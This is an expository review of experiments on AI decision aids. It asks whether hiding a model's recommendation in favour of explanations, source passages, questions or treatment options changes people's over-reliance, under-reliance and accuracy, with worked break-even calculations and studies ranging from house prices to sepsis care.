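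With a model that is right 90% of the time, hiding the answer lowers accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Giving a different answer from the model's is a mistake nine times out of ten, and the explanation-only group did so in 41% of the cases where the model was right. All three groups would score below the 90% that someone would get by copying the model every time.

### The break-even point

Suppose that hiding the answer lowers over-reliance by $\Delta O$ and raises under-reliance by $\Delta U$. It improves accuracy only if what people gain on the model's wrong answers exceeds what they lose on its right ones, which means

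$$\frac{p}{1-p} < c\,\frac{\Delta O}{\Delta U}$$

For the explanation-only aid, $\Delta O$ was 0.197 and $\Delta U$ was 0.234. With $c = 1$, hiding the answer helps only if the odds that the model is right are below 0.84, which means $p$ is below about 0.46. With $c = 0.5$, the limit on $p$ falls to about 0.30, which is below the accuracy of guessing at random among three prices. If the model is right 90% of the time, then even with $c = 1$, hiding the answer would help only if it lowered over-reliance by more than nine points for every point it added to under-reliance.

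The hypothesis-driven aid lowered over-reliance by about as much as the explanation-only aid (0.206) but raised under-reliance by only 0.066. It therefore beats the recommendation when the model is right less than about 76% of the time, or 61% if $c$ is 0.5. Many models in use are more accurate than that, but some are not. On these rates, it also beats the explanation-only aid whatever the model's accuracy, because it had less over-reliance and less under-reliance.

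### Do the rates carry over?

These estimates take rates from one task, with lay people and a model that was right half the time, and apply them to models of quite different accuracy, where the rates may well differ. Le and colleagues also chose their houses so that half of the model's mistakes were made with high confidence. A well-calibrated model makes most of its mistakes when its confidence is low, and people may find those easier to catch. In ordinary use, people would also learn roughly how accurate the model is, and those who could see its answers would probably follow an accurate model more often.

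One can check part of this against other experiments. In the hotel-review experiment by Lai and Tan, 80 people saw the model's answer together with shaded words. They got 72.5% of the reviews right and agreed with the model on 78.7% of them, and the model itself was right on 87%. Agreement is $p(1-U) + (1-p)O$, and $c$ is 1 because a review is either genuine or fake. Adding agreement to accuracy therefore gives

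$$0.787 + 0.725 = 2p(1-U) + (1-p)$$

which puts under-reliance at about 21% and over-reliance at about 74%.

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 95 people, about half of them trained tutors, to judge whether a tutor's comment was effective praise (roughly, praise for a student's effort rather than her ability). GPT-4 labelled each comment, and the researchers arranged for 16 of every 20 labels to be correct. Some versions of the task added written reasons, highlighted phrases, or both.

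| Experiment (recommendation with explanation) | Model is right on | Under-reliance | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 50% | 18% | 74% |
| Hotel reviews, label and shading | 87% | 21% | 74% |
| Tutors' praise, label, reasons and highlights | 80% | 12% | 78% |

The three pairs are surprisingly close given how much the tasks and models differ, so the recommendation side of the calculation may be fairly safe to carry over. There is less reason to trust the explanation-only side, because how often people disagree with an answer they can't see must depend a lot on how well they can read the explanation.

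Chen and colleagues also had everyone judge some comments without any AI. On comments the AI mislabelled, people who saw no label gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. If people and the model also found the same houses hard, the aid may have caused little of the 54% over-reliance in the explanation-only house-price group.

If an explanation has little influence on people, they will be about as accurate as they would be alone, and hiding the answer loses whatever accuracy it would have added. The answer added little in the praise experiment, where accuracy was about 71% without AI, 72% with the label alone and 75% with the label, reasons and highlights. People would have scored 80% by following the label every time. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over the label alone, and they raised the time per comment from about 6 or 7 seconds to between 10 and 13. The written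 reasons raised over-reliance and lowered under-reliance, so they seem to have worked mainly by making people agree with the label more often.

### Highlights without the answer

Some earlier experiments directly compared highlights shown with and without the model's answer. They used older models and crowd workers, so their accuracy figures are weak evidence of what current systems can do, but few other experiments vary the highlights and the answer separately.

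In Lai and Tan's experiment, people who saw only the model's answer were right 61.9% of the time, and people who saw only the shaded words did worse. People who saw both were right 72.5% of the time, so hiding the answer from people who had the shading lowered accuracy by more than ten points. People who saw the answer with a statement of the model's accuracy, but no shading, were right 74.6% of the time.

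Part of the gain came from persuasion. Even shading ten words at random made people follow the visible answer more often than no shading did, although real shading had a stronger effect. Lai and Tan also told some people that the model was right only 50% of the time, and they still did better than people who saw its answer with no accuracy statement. Because the model was much more accurate than its users, anything that made them agree with it more would raise their accuracy.

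Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) made this objection to earlier experiments, including Lai and Tan's, in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*. They argued that explanations are worth having only if people overturn the model's mistakes more often than they reject its correct answers. To test that, they needed a model that made enough mistakes.

One study used 96 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, chosen to include many that its model had misclassified. One group of workers said whether they found each comment toxic. Another 480 workers then guessed what share of the first group had found a comment toxic, choosing from four bands that ranged from a small minority to a large majority. The model highlighted in red the passages it classified as toxic. Its predictions matched the first group's verdicts on only 37.5% of the comments,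 though it had been right on 86% of an ordinary sample, measured against the original labels.

| What people saw | Accuracy | Agreement with the model | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 54.4% | 43.2% | 10.2 |
| Highlights only | 51.4% | 43.6% | 9.8 |
| Prediction only | 52.5% | 53.5% | 11.9 |
| Prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 53.3% | 10.0 |

None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a change of five points, so it could have missed smaller effects. Agreement with the model rose by ten points when people saw its predictions and hardly changed when they saw only the highlights. People also took longer when a prediction was visible, and the highlights removed that extra time.

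Hiding the model's answer barely reduced accuracy here because seeing it barely helped. People who had the highlights also did no better than people who read the comments unaided. Carton and colleagues argued that combining people with a model could help most on tasks where the two are about equally accurate but make mistakes on different cases.

Lai and colleagues tested red and green highlights on the same hotel reviews. When people saw these highlights, hiding the model's answer did not significantly reduce their accuracy, but they still did worse than the model on average. Of the 320 people whose help included the highlights, 26 did better than the model on the 20 reviews they judged. Only two of 480 people did so in an earlier experiment without any help during the task. Some of the 26 may have been lucky, because 20 reviews is a small sample.

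Written explanations can also reveal most of the answer. In *BiasX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues gave people moderating social media posts a sentence describing the social bias implied by each post. On toxic posts that were hard to recognise, explanations written by experts improved results by 7.2%, compared with 2.4% for explanations written by GPT-3.5. As *BiasX* describes it, the experiment varied the explanations but never added a verdict, so it doesn't measure how much a verdict would have helped. It does show that the benefit of explanations can depend heavily on their quality, and a reader without a recommendation has little else to rely on.

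### Equal accuracy, different errors

A content moderator who leaves a threat online and one who deletes a harmless joke have each made one mistake, and a figure for accuracy counts them the same. Signal detection theory separates two things that accuracy mixes together. Sensitivity, written $d'$, is how well a person can tell true cases from false ones:

$$d' = Z(H) - Z(F)$$

$H$, $F$ and $Z$ mean the same as in the earlier formula for the criterion, which measures how much evidence she needs before she says yes.

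Suppose two analysts each review 100 suspects, 50 of them guilty:

| | Strict analyst | Lenient analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty suspects identified | 30 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Innocent suspects accused | 10 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Right decisions | 70 | 70 |
| Sensitivity | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Criterion | +0.29 | −0.29 |

The two analysts are equally accurate and equally good at telling the guilty from the innocent, but the lenient analyst accuses twice as many innocent people and misses half as many guilty ones. If a false accusation does five times as much harm as a miss, the strict analyst's errors add up to 70 units of harm and the lenient analyst's add up to 110. If a miss does five times as much harm as a false accusation, the strict analyst's total is 110 and the lenient analyst's is 70.

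Benk and Miller argue that recommendations make people more lenient analysts without anyone noticing. In their word-puzzle experiment, participants did ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without. The groups that saw a recommendation, alone or with an explanation, lowered their criterion between the two sets, meaning they became more lenient, while the unaided and hypothesis-driven groups kept theirs about the same. Neither sensitivity nor accuracy differed significantly between the groups. People who knew more about this kind of puzzle had higher sensitivity, but their criterion was no different.

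The result is less worrying than the example of the analysts suggests. The analysts are equally accurate because their criteria are equally far from zero, on opposite sides. Benk and Miller's participants had a strict criterion, well above zero, so lowering it should make them more accurate. If half the puzzles contained the theme, a person with a sensitivity of 1 would get 60% right at the unaided group's criterion of 1.16. She would get 62% right after the drop in criterion that Benk and Miller found for a recommendation alone, and 64% after the drop for a recommendation with an explanation. With ten puzzles per person in each phase, the experiment could easily have missed gains of that size, so recommendations might have helped a little despite the reported "same performance".

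Their experiment also does not show that hiding the answer leaves people's standards unchanged. The hypothesis-driven group explored evidence on its own initiative, and no group saw a one-sided explanation without its recommendation. Carton and colleagues did have such a group, and its errors changed. Their reported shares of right answers, false negatives and false positives add up to 100%, so a false negative must be a comment that someone rated as less toxic than it was, and a false positive a comment rated as more toxic. People who read the comments unaided rated 27.6% of them too low and 17.9% too high. People who saw highlights but no recommendation rated 35.3% too low and 13.3% too high, and both changes were significant.

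The comments without highlights are probably the reason. The model highlighted little or nothing in the roughly half of comments it considered harmless, and a comment with no red in it looks as if somebody has already cleared it. Carton and colleagues think that people also concentrated on the red passages and overlooked toxic content elsewhere. In either case, the model's hidden answer influenced people through the explanation and led them to miss more toxic content.

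### When hiding the answer is cheap

Hiding the answer lowers accuracy only a little when the explanation settles the question anyway. In the meal quiz, the assistant was always right, so accuracy was $1 - U$ and departing from its answer could not improve it, which should favour showing the answer. The explanation-only aid still had an immediate benefit at least as large as that of the recommendation with an explanation, presumably because the avocado sentence nearly gives the answer away. The coloured highlights lower accuracy only a little for the same reason. But explanations this revealing also remove much of the work that the designer meant to leave to the person.

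Withholding the recommendation also loses little accuracy when the model is often wrong, as in Carton and colleagues' sample. But at the house-price rates, the model must be wrong more than half the time for this to hold, and such a model is rarely worth consulting in any form.

An aid could show a recommendation on some houses and withhold it on others, depending on the model's confidence. If the model's stated probabilities are accurate, its top answer among three always has at least a one-in-three chance of being right, which is already above the explanation-only aid's break-even point of 30% for $c = 0.5$. Even with $c = 1$, hiding the answer would help only on houses where the model gave its top answer less than a 46% chance. The hypothesis-driven aid's break-even points are higher, at 61% and 76%, so a designer might reasonably show a recommendation when the model is confident and evidence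 for every option when it isn't. These break-even points come from rates averaged over confident and unsure cases, so they may not hold for each kind of case separately, and none of these experiments tested such an aid.

Hiding the answer lowers accuracy a lot when the model is much better than the person and the explanation is hard to turn into an answer. The hotel reviews with single-colour shading are one example, and house prices with a 90% accurate model would be another. In such cases, hiding the answer needs a justification other than average accuracy.

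One candidate is the difference in harm between errors. Suppose that following a wrong recommendation does $k$ times as much damage as rejecting a right one, as when the wrong recommendation is for a dangerous operation and rejecting a right one only delays treatment. With $c = 1$, the break-even condition becomes

$$\frac{p}{1-p} < k\,\frac{\Delta O}{\Delta U}$$

With $k = 10$ and the explanation-only house-price rates, hiding the answer does less harm overall as long as the model is right less than about 89% of the time. But if the model warns of sepsis and the serious mistake is to ignore a correct warning, $k$ is well below 1, and hiding the warning would be justified only if the model were very bad.

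## Source passages, two-sided arguments and questions from language models

Most of the aids so far come from classification models, which can show only features, weights or highlights when the answer is hidden. A language model gives designers more options because it works with text. It can retrieve passages for the user to read, write an argument for each possible answer, or turn its explanation into a question. It can also comment on the user's own written reasoning.

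Source passages, two-sided arguments and questions leave the user different amounts of work. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) uses the example claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. If the aid retrieves passages, the user gets several paragraphs of Wikipedia and has to find and combine the sentences about visits and moons. If the aid writes two arguments, the user can skip the search but has to judge which argument is sound. ChatGPT's argument against this claim wrongly counted proposed missions as visits and treated Neptune's 14 moons as contradicting "more than 13". A question such as "Does a proposed mission count as a visit?" would leave the user only one step, but it would already contain most of the answer.

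### Passages, verdicts and two arguments

Si and colleagues had 80 crowdworkers judge 20 claims each, half of them true. Other crowdworkers had written the claims to fool people, and checking each one required evidence from at least two Wikipedia sentences. One group of 16 saw only the claims. A second group also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs, and a third saw a short ChatGPT explanation that included its verdict. A fourth saw ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim side by side, without a verdict. A fifth saw both the paragraphs and the explanation with its verdict.

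ChatGPT's verdicts were right on 78% of the claims. People were right this often:

| What people saw | Verdict visible | When ChatGPT was right | When ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | No | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | No | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | Yes | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | No | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | Yes | 87% | 43% |

Over all the claims, people were right 73% of the time with passages, 74% with the explanation and 59% unaided. They took about one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the passages. But when the verdict was wrong, people who saw it did worse than people who had no help.

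The same break-even calculation as for house prices, here with $c = 1$, determines whether hiding the verdict improves decisions. Compared with the explanation, the passages lowered agreement with wrong verdicts by 19 points and raised disagreement with right ones by 8. At these rates, people decide better with the passages than with the explanation if ChatGPT is right less than about 70% of the time. For the two-sided arguments, the threshold is 60%. Both thresholds are well above the 46% for the explanation-only house-price aid, probably because a passage is easier to use than a set of weights for a price that isn't shown.

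The passages raised accuracy by 18 points on the claims ChatGPT got right but by only five on the claims it got wrong, where readers did little better than chance. One likely reason is that ChatGPT worked from the same ten paragraphs as the readers. Its verdicts were right on 80% of claims when the paragraphs contained all the necessary evidence and on 68% when they did not. People's accuracy also fell when evidence was missing, and hiding the verdict doesn't fix that.

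People shown two arguments often had an easier way to reach an answer than weighing the evidence. Si and colleagues classified people's written reasons and found that 42% of judgements rested on which argument was more convincing. One participant thought the argument for a claim seemed to be "trying too hard". In another 27%, both arguments supported the same answer because ChatGPT had failed to argue for the wrong side. In those cases, the arguments revealed the model's answer almost as plainly as coloured highlights do.

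When both arguments were fluent, readers without the source passage could only guess which was true. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins, when he was fifth. ChatGPT wrote "third" in one argument and "fifth" in the other, citing Wikipedia both times.

The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because it had 16 people per group and used a version of GPT-3.5 from the summer of 2023. If a newer model were right on 95% of such claims and people behaved as they did in the experiment, people would judge about 84% of claims correctly with the verdict and 78% with the passages. But they might behave differently with a newer model. Among people who saw only the explanation and correctly rejected a wrong verdict, the most common reason (41%) was that the explanation contradicted itself. Better models probably contradict themselves less, which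 would leave readers with fewer clues when a verdict is wrong.

### Evidence for the cases a model finds hard

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, ran a larger follow-up at Google DeepMind. The task was to check 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, the company's language model. A fact-checking model searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and rated each sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and used the share of runs that gave the most common rating as its confidence. The model was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual human raters.

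On the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or lower, people's majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the model was right 60.5% of the time. Leaving these sentences to people and the rest to the model brought overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tried ten forms of assistance on the uncertain sentences. Showing the model's ratings and confidence led people to over-rely on the model. Showing only search results and quoted evidence helped when the model was right and did not hurt when it was wrong. With this aid, combined accuracy rose to 91.3%, so people must have been right on roughly 85% of the uncertain sentences.

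This is close to the aid suggested earlier, which would show a recommendation when the model is confident and evidence when it isn't. But here nobody reviewed the confident ratings. As raters got better at the task with practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the forms of assistance that pushed them hardest towards an answer became harmful.

Showing people a few candidate answers is a simpler way to avoid recommending one. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two most likely answers to 122 questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on the 46 questions the model got right. On the 76 it got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Si and colleagues' passages produced almost the same gains, 18 points when the model was right and 5 when it was wrong. In both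 experiments, people avoided the losses that a wrong recommendation can cause, but they got little help on questions the model got wrong.

Passages can also make people too reluctant to accept an AI's answers. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked answers that an AI had given, using the source document alone, passages retrieved from it, or a language model's explanation. People relied on the answers more when they had the explanation, and they missed more errors. The passages lowered people's reliance on the answers, and they tended to rely on them too little. Everyone could see the answer they were checking, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an aid hides the answer.

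### When people read the evidence anyway

The nutrition experiments suggested that people neglect an explanation when a recommendation appears beside it. Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, found that people may still read source documents. Their 208 participants saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with a language model's verdict and the model's certainty as a percentage. Some also saw a written explanation of the verdict or of the model's uncertainty. Participants could click to open two evidence documents on the same screen.

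About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In experiments where the evidence was behind a link to another website, between 10% and 28% of people clicked. Participants also marked what each of their decisions was based on, and could mark more than one source:

| Source | Share of decisions |
|---|---|
| Evidence documents | 67.8% |
| AI's explanation | 51.8% |
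| AI's verdict | 41.1% |
| AI's stated certainty | 31.0% |
| Own knowledge | 20.3% |

Everyone saw the verdict, so the study did not test the effect of hiding it. The pilot study is more relevant to that question. Warren and colleagues first gave people unlimited time to judge whether each claim was true. In the first three sessions, where people thought aloud as they worked, they often read the evidence and ignored the verdict and the explanation. The researchers wanted people to evaluate the AI, so they changed the question to whether to use its prediction or do more research, and limited people to five minutes per claim.

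The pilot had only three sessions, and people may read more carefully than usual when they are talking to a researcher. Still, it suggests that hiding the verdict might change little when the evidence is short and close at hand and the reader has time.

Written explanations replaced some of the reading, as 55% to 57% of people who had one opened all the documents, compared with 83% of those who didn't. However, people with explanations were no more likely to accept wrong verdicts. Warren and colleagues suggest that this is because the explanations quoted the evidence and explained how it related to the verdict, which made mismatches easier to see. Participants accepted 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. That 36% is well below the over-reliance of 74% to 78% in the earlier experiments, but people here could decline a verdict without giving an answer of their own.

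The passages also had a weakness. Warren and colleagues had removed the names of the sources, and people tried to judge each document's reliability from its format and language. Several trusted documents because they contained statistics.

### Explanations turned into questions

A question can direct someone to a consideration without stating a conclusion. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* with 204 people who judged whether statements about divisive social issues were logically valid. One group got no feedback, another got an ordinary causal explanation from the AI, and a third got the same kind of information as a question. The AI was always correct.

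Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning* reproduces one of the statements, that governments cannot bring about equality of opportunity because a British equality bill of 2010 was repealed. In its feedback, the AI asked whether, if one bill did not achieve this, it follows that no other government action could.

In MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, people who got questions were significantly better at recognising flawed statements than people who got explanations or no feedback. They also had a stronger desire to check the information against other sources.

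This supports the idea that people benefit from finishing the reasoning themselves, but the example question leaves them little to finish. It points out the gap between one bill and all government action, and its wording suggests that the answer is no. Like the avocado sentence, it omits the verdict but makes it easy to infer.

A question like this one invites doubt, so a gain on flawed statements could come from a greater willingness to call any statement flawed (a change in criterion) as well as from a better ability to tell flawed statements from sound ones (sensitivity). The AI was always right, so the result can't show what happens when it raises a misleading doubt about a sound argument. People might resist a leading question less than a wrong verdict because a question doesn't look like a claim they could reject.

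*Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* measured how well people judged while they could see the questions. Talking with an AI doesn't necessarily build lasting skill. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people were about 21 points more accurate at telling true from false information with an AI's help, but their accuracy on new items without it fell over four weeks. Churina and colleagues likewise found that guided exploration with Althea produced no lasting gain on new claims.

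Designers can also write questions that hint less at an answer. *Questions* (2025) draws on Socratic questioning and research on explainable AI to set out a taxonomy for a "reflection machine" that asks decision-makers questions. A general question, such as "What evidence would change your mind?", does not hint at an answer, but it also gives the user no information, so she has to find any flaw herself.

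### Comments on the user's own reasoning

All the aids so far present the AI's material first and leave the user to work with it. Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, reversed the order. In their study, 21 people used a simulated trading platform to improve an investment portfolio for a cautious 40-year-old investing for about ten years. They chose among 31 exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares and trade like a single share.

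Each person used two assistants. RecommendAI suggested funds that suited the user's current portfolio. ExtendAI first asked users to write down what they planned to buy or sell and why, then inserted its comments into their text in bold. According to Reicherts and colleagues, people who start from a recommendation have to reason backward to what might justify it, whereas ExtendAI comments while they are reasoning forward from their own considerations.

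ExtendAI fitted into people's own thinking better than RecommendAI did. According to *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025), a later account of the same study, people made fewer trades with ExtendAI and their portfolios were slightly better diversified. They also seemed to feel that the decisions were more their own, whereas with RecommendAI they tended to blame the assistant for disappointing outcomes. But RecommendAI gave them more new ideas for less effort, and preferences split evenly between the two.

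The improvement and the sample were both small. ExtendAI did give advice, since its comments included suggestions, but it did not give people a ready-made answer to start from. Among the earlier designs, it is most like the explanation aimed at a person's likely mistake, except that ExtendAI could read the person's actual reasons. This may be why writing out their reasons first seemed to help people, while answering first did not help in the nutrition quiz, where the advice was the same whatever the person had been thinking.

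### Whether the user can check

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. Their standard of success is complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either would alone.

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. The AI answers whether a route exists from the entrance to the exit and draws the route it found. Finding a route may take a long search, but following a drawn one is quick. The user can therefore accept the AI's answer when the route works and search for herself when it doesn't. They point out that even this check can only confirm that a route exists, since a drawn route that runs through a wall doesn't prove that there is no other route.

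Highlighted text can let readers check an answer in one task but not in another. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source that names Ulm is enough to confirm where Albert Einstein was born. But highlighted praise for a film's special effects doesn't show whether the review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

Fok and Weld applied this test to 29 results from earlier studies. In five, the explanation let people verify the answer, and all five showed complementary performance. In the other 24 it did not, and only three of those showed complementary performance. In those three, people did equally well with only the AI's recommendation and confidence. The pattern fits the theory closely, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results were known. Researchers could test the theory more rigorously by classifying explanations before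 running the experiments.

Being able to check an AI's answers perfectly doesn't guarantee a large gain in accuracy. In another of their examples, an AI is right 10% of the time and people can always tell when it is. Someone who is 80% accurate alone would reach 82% with its help, and someone who is 50% accurate would reach 55%, because in the other 90% of cases people do no better than they would alone.

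Fok and Weld's account concerns aids that give a recommendation, so it doesn't directly settle whether to hide one. Without a recommendation, the user has only her own answer to check. If the explanation proves the answer, as a route drawn through a maze does, anyone who reads it knows the answer, and hiding the recommendation achieves little. If the explanation proves nothing, hiding the recommendation leaves her with reasons she can't check and without the answer they support. For example, she might see the weights behind a house-price estimate but not the price.

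Fok and Weld's reasoning favours showing evidence for every option over giving reasons for one. Suppose the maze has three exits and the question is which is closest. Drawing a route to one exit shows that it is reachable but not that it is the closest. Fok and Weld conjecture that drawing the shortest route to each exit would lead to complementary performance, which is much the same idea as the hypothesis-driven aid.

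On this view, source passages are also better than reasons written by a model, provided that the passages are trustworthy and contain the decisive fact. A reader with the right paragraph about Joe Torre can see that he was fifth, whereas two generated arguments give her two different numbers. For a single decision, it matters less whether an explanation is faithful to the model's computation than whether it lets the reader check an answer. Like a status display, a passage doesn't describe the model at all.

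The drawback is that checking one claim takes a lot of reading, with ten paragraphs of nearly 190 words each. Written reasons that point to the relevant sentence could shorten the search. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching, where people change their decision when they should, by 12%. Si and colleagues tested explanations that cited the passages, but those explanations included a verdict. People who had both the explanations and the passages took slightly longer than people with the passages alone, and did worse when the verdict was wrong. None of these experiments tested cited reasons with the verdict removed.

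As with the maze, a source passage can confirm that a claim is true, but a reader who finds no confirming sentence can't tell whether the claim is false or the search missed something. In Si and colleagues' experiment, one false claim was that the Bee Gees had toured eleven times. A participant read the passages, found mentions of a couple of tours but nothing about eleven, and judged the claim true.

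## Experts, time pressure and preference

Most participants in the earlier experiments on houses, claims and hotel reviews were laypeople, and few had to hurry. Experts may use an aid differently, because they can check its evidence against their training and may be less willing to take advice. Recent experiments have tested this with doctors, in one case under time pressure.

### Trauma decisions against a clock

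When a badly injured child arrives at a trauma centre, the team must quickly decide whether the child needs a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) designed two displays to help with these decisions. The first, which they call information synthesis, listed findings as the team reported them and marked abnormal or changing values. This is information automation, because it described the patient rather than a model's reasons. The second display showed the same information, then added a risk estimate and a recommendation for each treatment when the report ended.

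The researchers tested the displays on 35 surgeons, emergency physicians and other providers from six American hospital systems. Each participant worked through 12 cases, which were based on real patients and chosen because the right treatment was hard to judge. For each case, they listened to a spoken report of about 90 seconds and had to answer within 30 seconds after it ended. They had no AI in three cases, the synthesis in three, and the synthesis with recommendations in six. The researchers simulated the AI and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong. Participants knew the AI could make mistakes but not how often.

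| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis against no AI | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 | 0.33 |
| Synthesis and recommendation against no AI | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 | 0.01 |
| Synthesis and recommendation against synthesis | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 | 0.15 |

An odds ratio of 1.80 means the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high. Only the display with recommendations beat having no AI, but it did not differ significantly from the synthesis alone, which may also have helped. Doctors were right about 56% of the time without AI, and the interval for the synthesis is compatible with accuracy from roughly 50% to 72%.

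The recommendation probably explains only part of the advantage. The two AI displays were identical until the spoken report ended. Yet when doctors settled on an answer before then, they were right 64% of the time if a recommendation was due to follow and 55% of the time if they had the synthesis alone. Part of this gap arises because the 64% leaves out doctors who corrected a wrong answer after seeing a recommendation, but including those 16 corrections would lower the figure by only about three points. The rest of the gap may be due to chance or a difference between the cases, since nobody had seen a recommendation yet.

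Wrong recommendations did little visible harm. In 134 of the 408 decisions for which the AI had a recommendation, the doctor moved on to the next case before it appeared. A wrong recommendation appeared in 71 decisions, and doctors got 34 of those wrong. In 26 of the 34, they had already chosen the wrong answer, and only two doctors switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Correct recommendations also had limited influence, as doctors still got 69 of 203 decisions wrong after one appeared.

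By these counts, over-reliance was 48% and under-reliance was 34%, so the doctors followed the advice much less than people did in the house-price, hotel-review and tutoring experiments. The doctors were experts, but they had also usually answered before they saw the advice, so the experiment can't show whether expertise or answering first made them follow it less.

Neither display changed how long doctors took. But their times could not vary much, because everyone heard the same report and most doctors gave their final answer while it was still playing. In about half of the decisions, they chose a first answer before hearing any physical examination findings.

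In an emergency, an AI that waits for all the facts often makes its recommendation after the doctor has decided, and one that doesn't wait is less likely to be right. A synthesis avoids this problem because it can add each finding as it arrives.

### Divided opinions among doctors

Before building the displays, Mastrianni and colleagues surveyed 19 physicians about what an aid for transfusion decisions should show. Seventeen wanted it to recommend an intervention, and 15 wanted to see the patient information behind the model's output. In interviews, some physicians found risk levels alone hard to interpret. One said a "medium risk" label would leave it unclear whether the AI was recommending the treatment.

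After the experiment, participants ranked the three kinds of support. They preferred the display with recommendations to no AI (p = 0.049), and none of the rankings differed significantly between the two AI displays.

Participants were split on the recommendations themselves. Eighteen had considered them, and 12 said they had ignored them. One emergency physician found a conflicting recommendation useful even when it was wrong, because it "forces me to stop and think". A surgeon found disagreement with the AI "discomfiting". Others worried that if they overrode a recommendation and the patient did badly, colleagues would distrust them or they would face legal trouble. A surgical resident thought that junior doctors might be afraid to go against the AI.

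Participants worried less about the synthesis, which one resident expected to be "pretty objective". Only a few pointed out that it could emphasise the wrong finding or leave out an important one. Mastrianni and colleagues therefore suspect that doctors examine a synthesis less critically than a recommendation. This concern is reasonable, since highlights without a verdict led people to miss more toxic content in Carton and colleagues' experiment on toxic comments. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that a display should also list what the team has not yet measured.

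### One recommendation or several options

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat the resulting low blood pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise it, but both can do harm. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested how directive an AI aid for these decisions should be.

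Their aid compares a patient with 100 similar earlier patients, works out how many died under each of 12 treatment plans, and recommends the plan with the lowest death rate. They first checked it against the records of 6,928 patients. Overall, its choices were associated with better outcomes than the treatments doctors had given. That advantage disappeared when the plausible treatments varied widely or many measurements were abnormal.

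The researchers then wrote up six complex cases and recruited 228 American critical care physicians. Each physician treated four to six of the cases and saw advice on all but one. One group saw a single recommended treatment, another saw two or three options to consider, and a third group saw one to three options to avoid. Five sepsis experts had already rated the 14 to 16 plans available for each case, and a decision counted as optimal if no other plan for that case had a higher rating.

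| What physicians saw | Optimal decisions | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians given one recommended treatment did significantly better than physicians given options to avoid (p = 0.002). No format differed significantly from no advice, although the single recommendation came close (odds ratio 1.69, p = 0.077).

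The result goes against the expectation that less directive advice protects people better from a poor model. But every format named treatments, so the result doesn't show how physicians would do with an explanation-only aid. Testing that would have required a group that saw, for example, how the patient differed from similar ones, with no treatment named.

Sivaraman and colleagues examined how physicians who saw one recommended treatment did far better than the recommendation itself. They placed the plans on a grid, with fluids on one axis and vasopressors on the other, and called a plan adjacent to the recommended one if it matched on one axis and was one step away on the other.

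Physicians given advice chose the exact recommended plan 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for physicians without advice, and the rate was not significantly lower when the advice was poor. They chose an adjacent plan more often than physicians without advice when the advice was poor (38.8% vs. 25.5%, p = 0.09) and less often when it was good (21.3% vs. 48.7%).

Physicians who adjusted the aid's recommendation usually accepted its advice on fluids and changed its advice on vasopressors. One patient in the experiment, called Deborah, had pneumonia and falling blood pressure. In her case, the share of physicians who withheld fluids and added a vasopressor, a plan close to the one the aid recommended, was 18 percentage points higher with the recommendation than without it.

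Sivaraman and colleagues think that disagreeing with a recommendation made the physicians reconsider the patient. Another possibility is that the poor recommendations happened to be close to the best treatment. When the advice was poor, the odds that an adjacent plan was optimal were 48 times the odds for a more distant one, so a physician who moved part of the way towards the recommendation was likely to end up on a good plan. If the recommendations had been further from the best treatment, moving towards them might have done harm. The analysis was exploratory and covered six cases, which is too few to separate these explanations.

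The other formats seem to have led physicians to put more effort into the advice and less into the patient. Five physicians who saw options to consider were confused or uncomfortable when the options conflicted. In the group that saw options to avoid, 23 said they would rather know what to do. All eight comments about extra burden came from these two groups. However, usability ratings did not differ significantly between the formats.

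Some physicians were interested in aids that inform without advising. Eight wanted the AI to summarise the patient, and three wanted it only to bring up evidence. None of them saw a design like that, so their comments are weak evidence of how they would have found it in use.

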